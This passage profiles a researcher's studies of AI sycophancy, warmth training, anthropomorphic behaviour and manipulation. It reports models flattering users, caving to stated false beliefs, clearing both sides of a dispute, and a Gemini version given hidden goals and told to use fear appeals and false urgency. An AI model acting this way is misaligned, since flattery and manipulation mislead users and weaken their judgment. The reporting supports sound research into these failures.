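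Finally, the team instructed the original models to be warm instead of retraining them. This reduced accuracy less, and less consistently, than retraining did. In the preprint, Qwen-32b's accuracy fell 4 points on plain questions and 9 when the user stated a false belief. Llama-70b became 4 points more accurate on plain questions and lost accuracy mainly when an upset user was also mistaken.

### Replications and criticism

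Shi, Mehreen and colleagues made the most direct challenge to the study in October 2026. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, they argued that the study lacked a version trained on the same conversations in their original tone. They built one from 15,870 ShareGPT conversations, about ten times as many as Ibrahim's team had used, and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters.

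The models trained without any change of tone also got worse. Averaged over the three models and the three question sets that both studies scored for accuracy (TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA), accuracy fell 6.3 points after ordinary training and 5.9 points after warm training. Shi and colleagues attributed the decline to distribution shift, meaning that the training conversations differed too much from the test questions.

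This objection is serious for small models, especially Llama-8b, which appears in both studies and had no cold version in Ibrahim's. It is less convincing for larger models. In the new experiment, ordinary training cut mathematics scores by 14 points in one model and 27 in another, whereas Ibrahim's warm models kept theirs. Losses that large could easily hide a smaller effect of tone. Shi and colleagues also used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, while Ibrahim's team had models answer in their own words, which leaves more room to hedge or flatter. Distribution shift alone also does not explain why Ibrahim's cold models held up after training on the same conversations.

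A second experiment by Shi and colleagues gives some support to the warmth study. They trained models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions, either with a warm tone throughout or with a tone suited to each subject. Most of the accuracy losses disappeared in both versions. But on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, the uniformly warm models lost 23, 9 and 13 points. When the tone varied by subject, one model gained 20 points and the other two lost 8 and 6.

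They also criticised the GPT-2 warmth score. When people judged which of two answers was more empathetic, the score matched their choice only 31% of the time, less often than chance. However, empathy is not quite the same as warmth, and for the *Nature* version Ibrahim's team had people confirm that the warm models' answers came across as warmer. The score's weakness therefore makes the warmth curves less informative but does little to undermine the main result.

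An independent researcher had already tried the missing comparison on GPT-4o, in the post *emergent sycophancy* on the forum LessWrong. The researcher trained three versions of the model, on ordinary, warm and cold answers, then put each through ten-step conversations with a simulated user who became increasingly delusional. The warm version went along with the delusions more than the ordinary one did, and the cold version did so less. This supports the claim that warmth has an effect beyond that of fine-tuning itself, though the test had only nine scripts and the researcher found the models' replies "more similar than different".

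The same researcher had trouble reproducing the original result on false beliefs. Adding a wrong belief improved about as many answers as it made worse. The researcher did not use the team's data or code, so the attempt is weak evidence against the finding. In the post, the researcher also questioned some items in TruthfulQA. For example, a model that answers "people tend to say bad luck" when asked what happens if you open an umbrella indoors may be marked wrong for not mentioning that the umbrella could knock something over.

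Mistakes in GPT-4o's grading are a real but limited concern. In a sample of 235 answers, GPT-4o agreed with two of the study's authors 90% and 86% of the time, and the two authors agreed with each other 96% of the time. Random mistakes at that rate would tend to shrink the measured difference between warm and original models. Mistakes would create a false difference only if GPT-4o graded warm answers more harshly.

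Related work suggests that the effect depends on the model. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai had 13 small models play 275 characters. More agreeable characters were more sycophantic in nine of the 13 models. Most models were less often sycophantic when playing a character than when responding as the ordinary assistant.

### Newer models and real users

All five models in the warmth study date from 2024, and the team tried only one training method. Companies may use more elaborate methods that balance warmth against accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues did not claim that every way of making a model warm has the same effect, but they expected many makers of companion apps to keep using simple fine-tuning like theirs. They suggested rewarding models for both warmth and accuracy, or training them on examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as the replies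 of skilled therapists.

*FIGS* (2026) finds that the tension persists in newer models. The eight it covers, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, are often sycophantic but rarely cold. An instruction to put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic, but it also made seven of them more likely to withhold validation that the user deserved. The experiment did not involve warmth training, so it cannot confirm the Oxford result, but it suggests that a simple instruction is not enough to reduce sycophancy while preserving deserved validation.

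It is harder to say how much this harms users. Ibrahim and colleagues noted that the tests may exaggerate the everyday risk, because people may seldom combine a factual question, a false belief and a confession of sadness in one message. They also noted that the risk could be greater than the tests suggest, because the training conversations were much less intimate than those on a companion app and the questions all had clear answers, unlike most personal problems.

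They also softened their language between the two versions. The preprint's title said that warmth training "makes" models less reliable, while the *Nature* title says it "can reduce accuracy". The new wording fits the evidence better because the results vary so much between models.

In an interview with Dolan (2026) for the psychology news site PsyPost, *Training AI chatbots to be warm and empathetic makes them less factually*, Ibrahim said, "I don't think the takeaway is 'warmth is bad'". She advised users not to treat a warm answer as more reliable, and she wanted developers to approach personality training more deliberately. She described the study as "the model-side end of the question" and said she was more interested in how such design choices affect people's wellbeing and relationships.

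## What has she done with Google DeepMind, Stanford and the UK AI Security Institute?

With these three partners, Ibrahim carried out the kinds of tests that her first Oxford papers had called for. In May 2024 she began an internship with Google DeepMind's ethics research team, working on safety evaluation, according to her website. In October 2025 she started visiting Diyi Yang's language and AI group at Stanford. That same month she won a Challenge Fund grant from the UK AI Security Institute for research on advice and on relationships between people and AI. The Responsible Youth Tech Power fund had given her a grant in February 2025 for research on young people and AI.

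By June 2026 her website also listed her as a research scientist at Google DeepMind, but gave no start date. The Knight First Amendment Institute mentions only that she was a student researcher there earlier. A March 2026 paper lists her affiliation as Google DeepMind, while one from May lists it as Oxford and discloses a recent contract with the company.

### A simulated user and three judges

During the internship she led the work on AnthroBench, a test of anthropomorphic behavior, meaning model output that makes a system seem human. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) describes 14 such behaviors, drawn from earlier research. Some are claims to be a person or to have a body or feelings, and others build a relationship with the user, for example through empathy. The team released the paper in February 2025,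 and ICLR, a machine learning conference, accepted it for 2026.

The test has three steps:

1. The researchers wrote 120 casual opening messages, such as a question about the system's favorite childhood activity. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, adapted each one to eight scenarios, two each for friendship, life coaching, career development and general planning. This produced 960 openings.
2. Gemini 1.5 Pro then played the user and talked with the system under test for five turns, so each system gave 4,800 replies.
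3. Three models, one each from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, checked every reply for 13 of the behaviors. A behavior counted as present if at least two of the three found it. For the fourteenth, first-person pronouns, a simple word count was enough.

The team tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. All four are 2024 models, so their scores are now mostly of historical interest. They behaved much alike. Relationship-building was the most frequent category of behavior. Only first-person pronouns and validation, such as telling users that their feelings make sense, appeared in more than half of every system's replies. Conversations about friendship contained the most anthropomorphic behavior.

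For nine of the 14 behaviors, at least half of first appearances came in the second turn or later, so a test of single replies would have missed them. This does not show that the behaviors become more likely as a conversation goes on, because more turns also give more chances for a behavior to appear. If a system had the same 10% chance of claiming a feeling in every reply, about 76% of five-turn conversations containing such a claim would have their first one after the first reply.

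Comparing consecutive replies gives better evidence of a build-up. A reply was more likely to contain anthropomorphic behavior if the previous one did, especially for the rarer claims about feelings and bodies. This may still partly reflect the topic, since a user who keeps asking about childhood invites more such claims.

To check whether the test matched people's perceptions, the team had 1,101 adults talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro. One was instructed to show many anthropomorphic behaviors and the other to show few. On average, people rated the first version 4 out of 5 for human-likeness and the second 3.25. They also used slightly more human terms for the first in their own written descriptions.

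Together, the behaviors therefore make a chatbot seem more human. But the two versions were deliberately very different, so the check can't show which of the 14 behaviors mattered, or whether people would notice the smaller differences between ordinary systems.

### Testing Gemini for manipulation

Ibrahim was the sixth of 12 authors on *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which Canfer Akbulut, Rasmi Elasmar and Abhishek Roy led. The team ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They defined manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, unlike rational persuasion, which offers evidence the person can weigh.

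Participants first gave a view on a public policy, on how to divide money between a safe fund and a risky one, or on which of two food supplements they preferred. The team then split them into three groups of roughly equal size:

- One group talked with a version of Gemini that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics.
- Another talked with a version that had a hidden goal but instructions not to deceive or invent facts.
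- A control group read one-sided information cards and did not talk with an AI.

Everyone then gave their view again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus payment for a donation, an investment or a trial of the supplement. The funds, supplements and charities were fictitious, and the team debriefed participants at the end.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of Gemini's replies contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, when it was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. But the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's views, and both did so more often than the cards.

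Gemini was most effective in finance, the only subject in which talking with it made people significantly more likely to commit money. It was least effective in health, where the version without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing views.

These results do not show that manipulation changed anyone's mind. No group talked with a chatbot that argued openly and honestly, so much of the effect could have come from ordinary argument or from a conversation being more engaging than a set of cards. For this reason, the researchers called their measure "persuasive efficacy". The results on policy were also similar despite a more than threefold difference in tactics, which suggests that the tactics added little.

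People were less likely to be persuaded by Gemini in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely in those where it disparaged other groups. These are only correlations, though, and Gemini may have appealed to guilt because a person was already resisting.

Results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Ibrahim's earlier persuasion study and her later work on personal advice included only Americans, so their results may not apply in other countries.

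### Flattery when there is no right answer

Tests of sycophancy usually check whether a model gives up a correct answer to agree with the user. This doesn't work for most personal advice, where there is no agreed answer. In May 2025, the paper *Social Sycophancy* proposed a broader measure, which was revised for ICLR the following year. Myra Cheng and Sunny Yu of Stanford led the work, and Ibrahim was the fifth of six authors.

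They built on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image that a person wants to keep up in front of others. A model is socially sycophantic if it protects the user's face too much, either by affirming the user or by avoiding any challenge. In the final version, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, scored three forms of this as

$$S = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\bigl(s_{model}(p) - s_{human}(p)\bigr)$$

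Here *P* is a set of questions, and *s* is 1 if a response to question *p* shows the behavior and 0 if it does not. A score of 0 means that the model does it as often as people do. GPT-4o labeled the responses, and its labels mostly agreed with those of three human annotators. On 3,027 requests for advice, the averages were:

| Behavior | 11 models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings or perspective | 72% | 22% |
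| Avoids direct guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Accepts the way the user frames the problem | 88% | 60% |

The fourth form is moral sycophancy, or siding with whoever is telling the story. The researchers took 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. In each case, readers had sided with the writer. The researchers then used GPT-4o to rewrite each post from the other person's point of view. On average, the models told both sides they were not in the wrong in 48% of cases. The rate ranged from 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for a small Llama model.

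This was a clear improvement on the 2025 version, which counted a model as sycophantic whenever it cleared someone whom Reddit readers had blamed. Such a verdict might have reflected different values from the readers' rather than sycophancy, but that explanation is less likely when a model clears both sides of the same dispute.

But the rewriting step is a weak point. In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a five-week project from early 2026, Wang found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. If those details were the reason to blame the other person, clearing both sides could be reasonable. When Wang used only faithful rewrites, the measured rate fell by 13 percentage points but remained substantial.

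The human baseline is also debatable because many of the human replies came from strangers on Reddit, who have little reason to be gentle. Friends would probably validate each other more often, so the gap between models and friends may be smaller than the one in the table.

Ibrahim worked on several other papers in 2026. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) links flattery to models' assumptions that users want validation. *Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of a task's effort a person hands over to AI. Ibrahim also co-wrote a position paper on anthropomorphism in language model research and a survey of how experts define sycophancy. The survey criticizes existing measures for often mixing up different behaviors, and *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) uses a narrow definition partly in response.

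### Three weeks of flattering advice

The Stanford visit and the UK grant both contributed to a study of how sycophantic advice affects people's relationships. For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran five preregistered experiments with 3,075 American adults between January and April 2026. Yang was the last author. All the chatbots were versions of GPT-4o. A sycophantic version affirmed the user's views, and a neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides. Two of the experiments added a version that challenged the user.

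In the first experiment, people said they wanted emotional support and reassurance about their own worth more from someone close to them than from an AI. In the second, people discussed a personal problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral version of the AI. Those who used the sycophantic version rated it higher for emotional support and reassurance, but did not find it significantly more informative.

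The third experiment was about the next conversation with a friend, partner or relative. After a single chat with the sycophantic version, people expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand the same problem. They were also more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough.

The main experiment lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants. Some had 12 conversations about personal matters with one of the three versions, and a control group used no assigned chatbot. The sycophantic group still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but by a margin 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than the neutral group's. They were also less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), although they spent about as much time with other people.

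The effects were small. The difference in satisfaction was 0.20 standard deviations, so a random person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than a random person from the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Ibrahim and her co-authors argued that even small effects could matter across hundreds of millions of users, which is true if the effects last.

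The evidence is also less uniform than the paper's title suggests. The "effortful" part comes from the third experiment, which measured expectations after one conversation. The satisfaction result comes from the three-week study, where satisfaction was an exploratory measure. The sycophantic version significantly affected only one of that study's four main outcomes, people's preference between AI and human advice. It did not significantly affect how well people felt understood by others, their intellectual humility or how favorably they compared themselves with the average person.

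The control group filled in only the first and last surveys, so the weekly comparison with the neutral group can't show whether flattery lowered satisfaction or the neutral chatbot raised it.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggested that the chatbot had raised the standard by which people judged their friends. Participants in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by people than by their chatbot, compared with only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. This smaller gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the effect on satisfaction. The explanation is plausible but hard to prove from participants' own ratings, because people who are unhappy with their friends may also feel less understood by them. The team also tested a rival explanation, that the chatbot had turned people against those they were in conflict with. In an extra experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation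 did not increase blame.

The researchers chose topics in which the user had done or was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, which made finding an effect more likely. But the study lasted only three weeks, and the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations. Many commercial systems have this memory, which could make them seem more understanding. *Tailored to you* (2026) builds on this research by following the effects of personalized models over time.

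In the last experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it often said it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Letting users choose a style is therefore unlikely to solve the problem by itself, although people had only three turns with each version and might choose differently after longer use.

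### Access and independence

A job at an AI company gives a researcher access and resources that are hard to get at a university. The manipulation study built on tests that Google had already reported in its safety documents for Gemini 3 Pro, so it was part of how the company assessed its own model. The team also had Google's experimental platform, staff to help collect data in three countries and the money to pay more than 10,000 participants.

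The same post creates a conflict of interest for someone who evaluates chatbots, whatever her intentions. Her employer sells one of the products being tested and competes with the makers of the others. The company may also influence which models researchers test and what they publish. The conflict matters most for the manipulation study, in which Google DeepMind staff designed the test, ran it on a Google model and interpreted the results. The company's internal ethics board, chaired by independent academics, supervised the work. The paper discloses all this, and its findings are not especially flattering to Gemini. The team published its protocols, so outsiders can repeat the test.

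Gemini also had four roles in AnthroBench. It was one of the systems tested, the simulated user, one of the three judge models and the chatbot in the human check. Using judge models from three companies reduces the risk of bias, and the broad pattern held when the team tried other simulated users on some of the systems. The paper lists Ibrahim under Oxford, with a footnote that she did the work while at Google DeepMind.

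*ELEPHANT* also lists her under Oxford, which does not show readers that she had interned at Google DeepMind, whose Gemini 1.5 Flash scored as the least sycophantic model overall. However, she was not a lead author, an OpenAI model did the scoring, and Cheng and colleagues published their code and data.

The study of personal advice has the fullest disclosure. It reports that Ibrahim was "recently in a contractual agreement with Google DeepMind", that another author worked for Microsoft and that the UK AI Security Institute funded Ibrahim. Rebecca Anselmetti, who has posts at both Oxford and the Institute, helped administer the project. The Institute does not sell chatbots, so its funding raises less concern about commercial bias. The experiments used GPT-4o, which belongs to Google's competitor OpenAI, but they compared versions of that same model under different instructions, so they do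 not suggest that OpenAI's products are worse than Google's.

Ibrahim has also presented her research to AI developers. In September 2025 she spoke about warmth and sycophancy to OpenAI's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, and to a Google DeepMind team that works on aligning AI with diverse values. In June 2026 she gave a talk on sycophancy to the safety team at Mistral, a French AI company.
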